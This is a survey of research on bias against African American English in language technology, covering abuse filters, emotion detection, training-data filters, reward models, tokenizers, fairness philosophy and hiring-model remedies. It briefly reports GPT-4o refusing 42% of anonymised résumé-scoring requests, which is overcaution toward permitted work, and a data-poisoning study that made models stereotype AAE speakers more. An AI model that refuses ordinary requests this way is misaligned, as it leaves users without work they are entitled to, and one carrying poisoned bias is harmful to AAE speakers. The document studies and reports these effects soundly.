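Tests of finished models can show that they treat African American English (AAE) differently from Standard American English (SAE), but not how they came to do so. To build a language model, developers collect web pages, discard those that look abusive or badly written, and split the remaining text into short units that the model learns to predict. They then adjust the model using human ratings. Researchers have found problems for AAE at each of these steps, but it is harder to tell which ones cause the bias. To show a cause, researchers have to change only one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Many studies have found only a correlation, such as between a tweet's dialect and the labels people give it.

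### Labels that confuse dialect with abuse

Filters for abusive language learn from posts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. Social media companies use these filters to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to clean up training text, so mistakes in the labels can affect both. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective, a filter from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can simply mean "him".

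Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that paid online workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets and census data. Tweets with higher AAE scores were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

They then trained a filter on each collection and measured its false positive rate:

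false positive rate = harmless posts that the filter flags / all harmless posts

The first filter flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that workers had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The second filter applied the label "abusive" to 26.0% of the AAE tweets that workers had not labelled that way, compared with 4.5% of such white-aligned tweets. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

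A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, because the first filter classified 94.3% of the AAE tweets correctly and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Suppose that workers label 900 of 1,000 AAE tweets offensive and 100 harmless. A filter that flags all 900, plus 46 of the harmless ones, classifies 954 tweets correctly, for an accuracy of 95.4%, but its false positive rate is 46%. Most tweets in the first collection were labelled "offensive", so a filter could reach high accuracy by flagging nearly everything.

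In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern in five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a simple filter on each and ran it on tweets by people who mostly wrote in Black-aligned or white-aligned English.

| Label | Who labelled the training tweets | Black-aligned tweets flagged (%) | White-aligned tweets flagged (%) |
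|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Researchers | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Sexism | Feminist and anti-racist activists | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Offensive | Paid workers | 17.3 | 6.5 |
| Harassment | Researchers | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Abusive | Paid workers | 17.8 | 8.0 |

The filters used 11 negative labels and gave nine of them significantly more often to Black-aligned tweets. The other two were "racism" labels, which the filters hardly ever used. The activists' labels produced one of the larger relative gaps, so choosing labelers who care about racism does not solve the problem.

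Some labellers may not have known the dialect. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the paid workers for one collection lived in Venezuela. Labellers' attitudes matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a later study by Sap and others in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

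### Are the tweets themselves different?

The two groups of tweets may differ in more than dialect. People tweet about different things, and some words common in AAE tweets, such as a reclaimed form of the N-word, are insults when other people use them. If AAE tweets contain more of these words, the filters might flag those tweets more often because of the words rather than the dialect itself.

This objection hardly applies to the false positive rates that Sap and colleagues measured, because the workers themselves had judged those tweets harmless. It matters more for their test of the first filter on a much larger set of unlabelled tweets, where AAE tweets got an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned ones. The common claim that AAE is "twice as likely" to be labelled offensive comes from this test. To call the difference a bias, they had to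 assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Ghimire made the bolder assumption that all 20,000 tweets in his test were harmless. The filter he tested scored AAE tweets 8.8 times as high for "identity hate", a score that reclaimed slurs could easily raise.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether vocabulary explains why filters flag Black-aligned tweets more often, by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The reclaimed form of the N-word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. One filter classified 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing "b*tch", however, another filter classified 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and only 2.7% of the white-aligned ones, a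 wider relative gap than among all tweets. Vocabulary therefore explains a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The dialect model relies on individual words, so a tweet that contains the N-word is more likely both to count as AAE and to get a negative label. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this circularity could have exaggerated the gaps.

Still, a difference in vocabulary doesn't justify the filters' judgements if they misclassify harmless uses of those words. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, uses the same slurs in hateful and friendly sentences. According to Sabadin and colleagues, four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. This is probably because swearing often appears in harmless training examples and reclaimed slurs seldom do. These results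 are five years old, and the newer tests by Sabadin and colleagues cover 11 languages but not AAE.

The best evidence on the labels comes from an experiment in which the tweets stayed the same. Sap and colleagues asked online workers to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw the estimated dialect, and the researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for the AAE tweets:

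| What workers saw | "Could offend someone" (%) | "Offends me" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Information about dialect or race made workers less likely to think that a tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly changed how offensive they found it themselves. Because nothing else differed between the groups, the missing information must have caused some of the offensive labels. However, workers who are asked to think about race may also try not to seem prejudiced, so the new labels may not be their honest opinions. Sap and colleagues did not train a filter on these labels, so the experiment does not show how much fairer such a filter would be.

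### Hearing anger in AAE

Software that detects emotions in text has a similar problem. Companies and researchers use it to analyse product reviews, monitor people's well-being and, in some cases, assess job applicants. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested such software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which contained many AAE features. Only Black annotators who spoke AAE labelled the emotions in the AAE-heavy tweets.

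Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion detection model, found anger in 60% of those in AAE and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but its false positive rate was 2.8 times as high for AAE tweets. It also missed joy four times as often in AAE tweets.

The study was small. Only three annotators spoke AAE, and one or two of them labelled each AAE tweet. The researchers also counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. The gap is unlikely to be explained by the fact that different people labelled the two groups of tweets. The AAE speakers generally saw more anger in tweets than the other annotators did, which should have reduced the number of false alarms for AAE tweets.

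Swearing and the N-word seem to account for some of the errors. They influenced the models and the annotators who did not speak AAE more than the annotators who did. This fits the idea that the models learned from labels by people who did not speak AAE, but Dorn and colleagues did not trace any errors to the training data. The tweets they studied also differed in content, so the result is a correlation.

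They then ran several models on 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census data. The more Black residents a neighbourhood had, the more anger the models tended to find there (a correlation of 0.27). Most of these tweets had no human labels, so some of the anger may have been real. But a city that used these models to measure the mood of its neighbourhoods would risk mistaking dialect for anger.

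### How AAE reaches the training data

Language models learn AAE mainly from web pages. Deas and colleagues used the tweet dialect model to look for AAE in 12 open collections of training text. They estimated that AAE made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in most of them. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the figure was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

These estimates are rough because the dialect model often misclassifies other web pages as AAE and may miss AAE in longer texts written mostly in SAE. Deas and colleagues call AAE underrepresented compared with the US population. This comparison is imperfect because many AAE speakers use SAE when they write online, but the amounts are tiny by any standard.

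The text that does get through is often a poor example of the dialect. Three native speakers judged documents from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and thought that 51% of those with AAE features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the supposed AAE documents shared a run of eight words or word fragments with hip-hop lyrics. A match of this length can be a coincidence, but even real lyrics are not a good guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

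The judges also considered 24.5% of the AAE texts stereotypical and 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to write. These two figures are weak evidence because the judges hardly agreed on either question. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text.

Filtering makes AAE rarer still. C4's makers removed pages containing any word on a list of banned terms. Deas and colleagues counted about 447,000 AAE documents without this filter and 281,000 with it, a loss of 37%. The whole collection shrank by only about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million documents. The filter also changed which features of AAE were common. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was among the most common features before filtering and much rarer afterwards. The filter caused these changes, since the two versions of C4 differ in nothing else. Some of the losses were intended, since the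 judges found fewer stereotypical and inappropriate texts in the filtered version.

Many developers use programs that score every page for language, toxicity or quality, and discard pages with low scores. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these programs on web pages, and 13 gave lower scores to AAE than to white-aligned English. But they chose AAE pages that the dialect model had scored at 0.8 or higher, and many pages with such scores are lists of search terms or artists' names, which a quality filter should reject. The lower scores may therefore be due as much to the dialect model's errors as to bias in the filters.

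A second test avoided this problem by using transcripts of real conversations in AAE, along with tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. The test included no SAE conversations for comparison, so it remains unclear whether AAE grammar lowers a text's score. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering, because transcripts of everyday AAE seldom appear online.

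A model that mostly sees AAE in lyrics, advertising and mockery could plausibly learn stereotypes about the people who use it. However, Deas and colleagues examined the text and did not train models on different versions of it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) did change the training data and found that a small share of corrupted examples led models to stereotype AAE speakers more. This shows that data can cause the bias, but not that ordinary web pages do.

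### Reward models that judge AAE less accurately

Post-training could correct biases a model has learned from the web. Developers often guide this training with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores the language model's answers. Training on human feedback improved GPT-3.5's descriptions of Black people but not its associations with African American English (AAE). Biased reward models are one possible reason those associations did not improve.

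Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to turn the prompts and answers into AAE, with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They then checked how often each reward model scored the better answer higher.

All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by between 1 and 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it preferred the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A language model that learned from such scores might be less safe for people who write in AAE.

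Mire and colleagues next compared the scores of the same answer in both dialects. All 17 models preferred the SAE version, most of them clearly. But when the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, most of them tweets, only six models significantly preferred SAE and nine preferred AAE. The human texts had no prompts, which is unusual for a reward model. But the artificial texts may have been unnatural. In an earlier study, AAE speakers rated texts produced with the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given lower scores for clumsy writing rather than for AAE. This could also explain part of the 4-point loss in accuracy, which the researchers measured only on artificial texts.

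The reward models also favoured answers in SAE when the prompt was in AAE. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used AAE. A model that understands AAE but answers in SAE may suit many people, so the loss of accuracy is more worrying.

Because the researchers changed only the dialect of the text, the experiment shows that AAE, or at least this version of it, causes the errors, but not why the reward models developed the weakness. The researchers found little AAE in reward models' training data and suggest that this partly explains the weakness, but they did not test the explanation by training a reward model with more AAE.

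### Testing each stage

In *The Dialect Tax* (August 2026), Yang used the same pairs of texts to look for disadvantages at every stage of the process. The study covers more of that process than any of the others.

**Tokens.** Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into common words or fragments of words, called tokens. "Building" might be a single token, while "buildin'" might become "build", "in" and an apostrophe. On average, seven tokenizers produced about seven more tokens per 100 words for AAE tweets than for SAE versions of the same tweets. Because many services charge by the token, AAE can cost slightly more to process.

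However, extra tokens do not seem to explain why a dialect is hard for a model. Yang also used artificial texts in several dialects and found that Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE, yet both were harder for models to predict than AAE.

Yang then ran an experiment to see whether tokens cause the difference in performance. Nine models answered reasoning questions in both dialects, first with their normal tokenizers and then with every word split into single characters. If the normal tokens were to blame, splitting all words in the same way should have narrowed the gap. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The models were also less certain what would come next in AAE in 93% of the pairs, whichever way the text was split. (Yang's introduction says that this second gap narrowed, but the detailed results do not bear that out.)

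The experiment is good evidence that the way a trained model splits text does not explain the accuracy gap. It cannot rule out that tokenization contributed to the gap during training, because these models had learned from ordinary tokens and changing the tokenizer afterwards does not change what they learned.

Linear probes on the models' activations could still distinguish the two dialects when the models received text as single characters. Their accuracy was 86.4% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 94.5% for the other eight models, only slightly lower than with normal tokens. The information about dialect in the activations therefore does not depend on the normal tokens, as one would expect of any model that keeps track of the words in a text.

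A text's learning signal is the direction in which training on it changes a model's internal numbers. Researchers can compare the signals from two texts. A similarity of 1 means that both texts would change the model in the same direction, and 0 means that the changes have nothing in common.

The AAE and SAE versions of the same problem had less similar effects (an average similarity of 0.35) than unrelated problems in SAE (0.57). Yang had expected the reverse, since the two versions teach the same thing. Deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE text had about the same effect as switching it to AAE (0.36). AAE was also much harder for all nine models to predict, with a perplexity about 75% higher on average.

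Yang concludes that models have more difficulty learning from AAE. The perplexity figures show that they have learned less about how AAE speakers write, but the comparison of directions is harder to interpret. The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark, and some types of problem repeat the same instructions, which could make their effects look alike. When a model learns to predict words, different words produce different changes even if the meaning is the same. Yang also measured the directions in models already trained on web text, so the results do not show what happened during that training.

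**Rewards.** Yang gave ten reward models the same problems with the same correct answers, changing only the dialect of the problem. Five models gave significantly higher scores to the SAE versions and three to the AAE versions. On average, the models favoured SAE for programming problems and AAE for logic and planning. All of these effects were small, and Mire and colleagues got mixed results with human texts. It is therefore doubtful that reward models are generally biased against AAE, and they may instead score it unreliably.

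**Finished models.** The reasoning questions covered programming, logic, mathematics and planning. These are some of the results when the models could reason step by step:

| Model | Correct answers, SAE (%) | Correct answers, AAE (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 |
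| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |

All eight models that Yang tested did worse in AAE than in SAE, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The strongest models did not have the smallest gaps. A few individual results were better in AAE. Qwen 3 8B, for example, solved 74.7% of the planning problems in AAE and 68.9% in SAE.

Unusual text alone does not seem to explain the gap. In smaller models, switching to AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while damaging the SAE text or translating it into another language lowered it by no more than 1.2 points. It is surprising that translation caused fewer errors than another dialect of English. One possible reason is that some of the AAE versions lost a detail needed to solve the problem. Yang corrected many mistakes in the benchmark, but the automatic check that both versions meant the same thing covered other texts instead. If the versions are equivalent,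 the dialect must be causing the extra errors, because nothing else changed.

Yang finds differences at every stage of training and concludes that the disadvantage builds up at each one, but Yang did not train any models and says that the experiments cannot identify when the disadvantage arises. Yang altered only the tokenizer of finished models, and this did not reduce the accuracy gap. The scarcity of AAE on the web may well be the main cause, since it could explain both the high perplexity and the wrong answers. To find out, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the amount of AAE in their training data, and others that differ only in their filters or only in their reward models.

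## What makes such inferences wrong

Most people would object to software that marks job applicants down for speaking African American English (AAE), but their reasons differ, and what an employer would have to change depends on the reason. In an invented example, applicants record answers to five questions, and a program transcribes every word correctly and gives each recording a mark out of 100. But when two applicants give the same answers, the one who speaks Standard American English (SAE) gets 70 and the one who speaks AAE gets 62.

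The simplest complaint is that 62 is the wrong mark. But if the employer finds in its records that AAE speakers have received slightly lower performance ratings, on average, after a year in the job, the developer can defend the eight-point difference as an accurate prediction.

### Inaccurate judgements

That defence depends on what the program predicts. Performance ratings come from supervisors, who may look down on AAE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives a similar example, in which an employer who wants reliable staff relies on references from previous employers. If those employers judged women more harshly than men for missing the same number of days, a program trained on the references will learn the prejudice, and it will look accurate when checked against the same references.

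Even fair ratings can reflect an earlier injustice, such as worse schools. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that an employer who acts on such ratings carries the injustice into a new part of people's lives. She considers this a moral reason not to act on them, though other reasons can outweigh it.

An accurate average is also wrong about many individuals. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch describes employers who hesitate to promote women because more women than men leave their careers for family reasons. This seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving. But every way of choosing staff makes some mistakes, so mistakes alone can't make the program wrong. Kathleen Creel and Hellman think arbitrary errors become a moral problem when they shut the same people out everywhere, as could happen if many employers bought the same program.

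Several philosophers think that even a program that predicted performance perfectly would be open to objection, because inaccuracy is not the only possible wrong.

### Treating people as individuals

The US Supreme Court has often said that the government must treat citizens as individuals and not "as simply components" of a racial group. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson accepts this principle but denies that it forbids conclusions based on race. In his view, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they shape their lives through their own choices. Respecting them as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices when it is relevant and available. Ignoring that evidence is like judging a work of art without considering anything the artist did to the raw materials. One of his examples is an employer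 who rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives a broader account, in which treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it reflects their choices. That information can include statistics about a group. Eidelson agrees that it can, and had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that treating someone as an individual does not rule out generalisations.

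On both accounts, the interview program is wrong if it uses dialect as a substitute for assessing the answers. If it assesses the answers fully and dialect still improves the prediction, Lippert-Rasmussen's account gives no reason to object, and Eidelson's gives only a limited one. Many AAE speakers can switch to SAE, and some may decide not to because they want to sound like themselves. Eidelson thinks such a choice deserves weight, so his account gives a reason to object if the program treats it as a lack of ability. That reason doesn't apply to applicants who speak AAE simply because they grew up with it.

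### Demeaning treatment

Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An action demeans someone if it expresses that they are less worthy of concern or respect, and if whoever does it has the power to put them down. What an action expresses depends on the setting. The city of Montgomery, Alabama, demeaned Black passengers by sending them to the back of the bus, but a school does not demean teenagers by sending them there. The victim does not have to feel humiliated. Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat and kept her dignity, but Hellman thinks the city still demeaned her.

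On this account, accuracy does not excuse the lower mark. People have long treated AAE as a sign of stupidity, and an employer has power over applicants, so marking someone down for the dialect repeats the insult even if the applicant never learns of it. The account is harder to apply to a program than to Montgomery's segregated buses, though. Everyone could see where people sat on the buses, whereas the eight points come from calculations that even the employer may not know about. Hellman treats an action's meaning as objective rather than dependent on how particular people interpret it, but it is debatable whether a hidden calculation expresses anything.

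In *Discrimination*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Sangiuliano raises a more general objection to Hellman's account, using the example of a tourist who unwittingly uses a foreign slur and harms nobody. It is unclear whether the word's meaning alone makes this wrong. If the slur did cause harm, or if the tourist should have known better, that would explain the wrong without Hellman's account.

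The interview program can do harm, because an eight-point difference may decide whether someone gets a job. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks such harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. Critics reply that one person's act adds almost nothing to a group's disadvantage. This reply is weaker against a program that scores thousands of applicants.

### Wrongful beliefs

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, the philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Her main example is Spencer, a waiter who expects a Black customer to tip less than white customers. He bears Black people no ill will, and he cites studies that found such a difference on average. Many philosophers would say he does nothing wrong unless he gives the customer worse service.

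Basu replies with the example of a security guard who believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. He hates the shop he works for, so he lets her leave, just as he would have if he had thought the purse was hers. Basu thinks he has still wronged Jada, because people care about what others believe about them as well as how others treat them.

One objection is that people can't choose their beliefs, so they can't have a duty not to hold certain ones. Basu answers that people have some control over their beliefs, since they can weigh the evidence, and that it is unclear whether wronging someone requires control. In a reply to her, *What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, Osborne describes the more orthodox view that what people owe each other is a moral matter, separate from the standards for justified belief. Basu also asks readers to assume from the start that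 Spencer seems to do something wrong, so her argument won't persuade anyone who thinks he doesn't. She leaves open which beliefs wrong people.

In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Basu proposes that how much evidence a belief needs depends on what is morally at stake. Average tips might then be enough to estimate next month's takings, but not to form a belief about a particular customer.

The interview program probably doesn't believe anything, but a recruiter who sees the 62 and concludes that the applicant expresses herself poorly does. On Basu's view, that belief could wrong the applicant even if she gets the job, and an accurate average would not excuse it. The same reasoning explains why someone might object to a language model that links AAE with laziness even if nobody has used it to make a decision, at least if people come to share the association.

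### Unwanted disclosure

Suppose the developer removes the eight-point penalty, but the program still writes "probably Black" in the applicant's file. She loses no marks, but she never chose to state her race. Her complaint is stronger if the guess is correct, because it then reveals something about her, though a wrong guess can harm her in other ways.

The employer could answer that nobody can hide how they speak and that a human interviewer would have heard it too, which is true of dialect but less true of race. Dialect is only a proxy for race, and few interviewers would put their guess about race into a database that other people can search.

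Sangiuliano describes a related idea that the philosopher Sophia Moreau calls deliberative freedom. People should be able to decide where to work or how to present themselves without always having to treat a trait such as their race as a disadvantage. An applicant who knows that the program penalises AAE has to plan every sentence around that penalty. Switching to SAE might save her the eight points, but it would not give her this freedom.

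Critics object that a trait only becomes such a burden when society treats the whole group badly, so the real wrong is the group's low standing. Moreau herself thinks discrimination can wrong people in several ways, including by keeping a group in a lower position or denying someone a basic opportunity. Her view fits the interview program better than any single explanation, because the same penalty can deny one applicant the job and lead another, who is hired, to watch her words for years.

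### When a job requires a way of speaking

An employer might reply that communication is part of the job, and sometimes this is plainly right. Air traffic controllers use set phrases so that pilots from many countries understand them immediately, and a newspaper published in Standard American English needs proofreaders who know the rules of that dialect.

Many teachers apply the same idea more widely, telling pupils that their home dialect is fine at home but SAE is appropriate at school and work. In *Undoing Appropriateness* (2015), Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa argue that this advice is less respectful than it sounds. They say listeners judge the speaker's race along with the words, and hear faults in the English of Black or Latino speakers that they would overlook in a white speaker. Learning SAE therefore does not guarantee equal treatment, and the advice leaves speakers to solve a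 problem that lies partly with their listeners.

There is some evidence for this. In Donald Rubin's experiments, the face shown with a voice affected how comprehensible people found the voice. John Baugh's telephone calls are also compatible with what Flores and Rosa say, even though he got more appointments in mostly white areas when he spoke SAE. The landlords probably took him for a white man, so his calls show that SAE can help a Black speaker whose race is unknown.

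To tell a job requirement from a habitual preference, an employer can ask what would go wrong if someone spoke differently. A pilot who misunderstands a controller may crash, while a warehouse worker who misunderstands "he be workin' late" can ask what it means. The employer can also ask who has to learn the language the job uses. Everyone has to learn the phrases of air traffic control, including SAE speakers. SAE speakers do have an advantage in proofreading, but the employer can test that skill with a page of text. How an applicant talks in an interview is a poor guide to it, because many AAE speakers write SAE.

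The hardest cases are jobs that involve talking to customers. An employer has a real problem if customers can't understand an employee. But if customers merely prefer SAE, the case is closer to one that Sangiuliano discusses, in which a restaurant owner would lose racist customers by hiring staff of a certain race. The staff's race would affect his profits, but refusing to hire people of that race still seems discriminatory.

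A call centre could find out which problem it has by playing recordings to customers and checking what they understood. Asking whether the speaker sounded professional would not show this, since the models in Törnberg's study often did not label AAE texts professional even when the content was the same. Courts have their own tests for whether a requirement is justified.

### Three formal criteria

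Computer scientists have tried to define fairness mathematically, and three criteria are common. The first, **equal error rates**, requires the interview program to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for AAE and SAE speakers. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who pass, and the false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants who fail. The second, **equal meaning of scores**, requires that among applicants with the same result, the same share of each group turn out to be suitable. The third, **counterfactual fairness**, requires that an applicant get the same result if only their group, or a cue to it, were different.

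The first two usually conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable people. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply, and that 500 of the SAE speakers and 320 of the AAE speakers are suitable, judging by supervisors' ratings. These numbers are invented and say nothing about real AAE speakers. The table compares two ways of marking the AAE speakers:

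| | SAE speakers | AAE speakers, equal meaning | AAE speakers, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, pass | 400 | 160 | 256 |
| Suitable, fail | 100 | 160 | 64 |
| Unsuitable, pass | 100 | 40 | 136 |
| Unsuitable, fail | 400 | 640 | 544 |
| Share of those who pass who are suitable | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% | 20% |

In the middle column, a pass means the same for both groups, and so does a fail, since 20% of those who fail in each group are suitable. But half of the suitable AAE speakers fail, compared with a fifth of the suitable SAE speakers. The last column removes that difference, but now a pass is weaker evidence that an AAE speaker is suitable.

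The reason is in this formula:

share of those who pass who are suitable = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

In this formula, b is the base rate, t is the share of suitable applicants who pass, and f is the false positive rate. If the error rates are equal, both groups have the same t (0.8) and f (0.2), so the result depends only on b. It is 80% when b is 0.5 and 65% when b is 0.32. Apart from unusual cases, both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal or the program makes no mistakes.

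This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so the program met one criterion and failed the other.

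The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks only equal meaning is necessary for fairness, because otherwise the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group. Others think an error's importance depends on its consequences. A false positive from COMPAS can keep someone in prison, but if officials used the same score to offer people help, a false positive would do little harm. In a job interview, a false negative harms the applicant. A suitable AAE speaker therefore has good reason to care more about the 50% in the middle column than about how much the employer can learn from a pass.

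Both criteria also depend on the supervisors' ratings being accurate. If supervisors had given 180 capable AAE speakers bad ratings because of how they talked, the true base rate would be 500 in both groups and the two criteria would no longer have to conflict. Nobody could tell this from the table. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues for moving from such formal tests to what he calls substantive fairness, which also covers the inequality around a decision. For the employer, that would mean finding out why the ratings differ before choosing between the two columns.

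### Changing the dialect but not the race

Counterfactual fairness avoids the conflict over base rates because it compares each applicant with an altered version of the same person. The interview program fails this test because it scores the same answers eight points lower when they are in AAE.

That test changes a cue. Changing the applicant's race is much harder, and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubts that it makes sense to change race while keeping everything else the same. She and the philosopher Lily Hu compare race with sex. Suppose a program has no data on anyone's sex but learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. If being male in a society partly means that people steer you towards mathematics, the program is still taking sex into account.

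The same difficulty arises in asking what score a Black applicant who speaks AAE would get if she were white. If she still spoke AAE, she would still get 62, and the program would seem not to discriminate by race. But if she had grown up white, she would probably speak SAE and get 70, and the program would seem to discriminate. Choosing between these answers requires first deciding whether her dialect counts as part of her race, which is much of what the test was supposed to settle. Hu criticizes such tests in general for this circularity, as Sangiuliano explains.

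Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can study the signals of race instead of race itself. A dialect swap, as in matched guise probing, does this. It measures the effect of the dialect, not the effect of being Black, which may also have influenced an applicant's schooling and what she had to say. It also doesn't show whether the program reacts to race, social class or unfamiliar grammar. But if the same answer scores eight points lower in her dialect, the swap still provides most of the evidence she needs.

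### The dilemma of awareness

Stopping a program from using race or dialect can be ineffective or harmful. Removing race from the data achieves little if the program can use a proxy for it, as lenders' programs can use postcodes. A program that could not take account of dialect would serve AAE speakers badly, because a speech recogniser has to learn how they pronounce words, and a filter for abusive posts has to learn which AAE phrases are harmless. When Sap and colleagues told people that a tweet was probably in AAE, fewer of them thought it could offend someone.

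Developers also need someone to label which speakers in their recordings use AAE, so that they can notice and correct a shortage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a collection can represent the population accurately and still contain too few members of a minority for a program to work well for them. If AAE speakers made up 5% of the population, a representative collection of 1,000 hours would include only 50 hours of their speech.

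Eidelson goes further and argues that respecting individuals can require considering their race. If prejudice has distorted the evidence about someone, as it may have distorted the supervisors' ratings, an employer who ignores race will misjudge what that person has achieved. Similarly, auditors can't compare how a lender treats Black and white applicants without knowing, or at least estimating, who is Black.

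Information about race and dialect that is meant to help people can also be used against them. A lender could use an auditor's estimates of race to turn away Black applicants, and an employer could screen people out using a dialect label meant to improve transcription. The label can also do harm unintentionally. When DeepSeek and GPT-4.0-mini compared paired tweets, telling them which one was in AAE increased their bias against it. Applicants may have good reason not to want anyone to hold such data, even to protect them.

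An employer can reduce the danger by giving race data to an auditor and keeping it out of the interview program. The employer can't keep dialect out of the program, because the program needs the recording to score the answers, and the recording includes the speaker's dialect.

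## Technical remedies and their results

An employer who screens applicants with a language model can tell it to ignore race and gender, or delete names from the applications first. Both measures are inexpensive and need no access to the model's weights or activations. Other remedies involve training the model further or altering its activations while it runs. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on names and only a few on dialect.

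### Instructions and missing names

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared telling models to ignore applicants' names with deleting the names. They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, under 12 male and 12 female names, and asked for scores from 1 to 10. A female name raised the score by 0.16 points on average. The instruction, which also told the models not to guess the applicant's gender, made no meaningful difference overall. It weakened the effect a little in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and strengthened it in Llama 3.3 70B. Deleting the names removed nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because its safety filter reacted to the placeholders that replaced the names.

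Deleting names worked so well because nothing else differed between the applicants, but real applications contain other clues to race. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies and volunteering typical of four ethnic groups in Singapore to 100 neutral résumés without names. They found that these clues can materially affect the outcome, and that asking a model to explain its decision may increase the bias.

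For *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao wrote 620 Australian résumés that all listed the same language and differed only in a short section on community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background in 75.7% of cases. They were always right when the clues were most explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69% when the clues were faintest. The clues hardly affected the models' decisions. Suitability scores for minority and Anglo-Australian applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a difference to appear.

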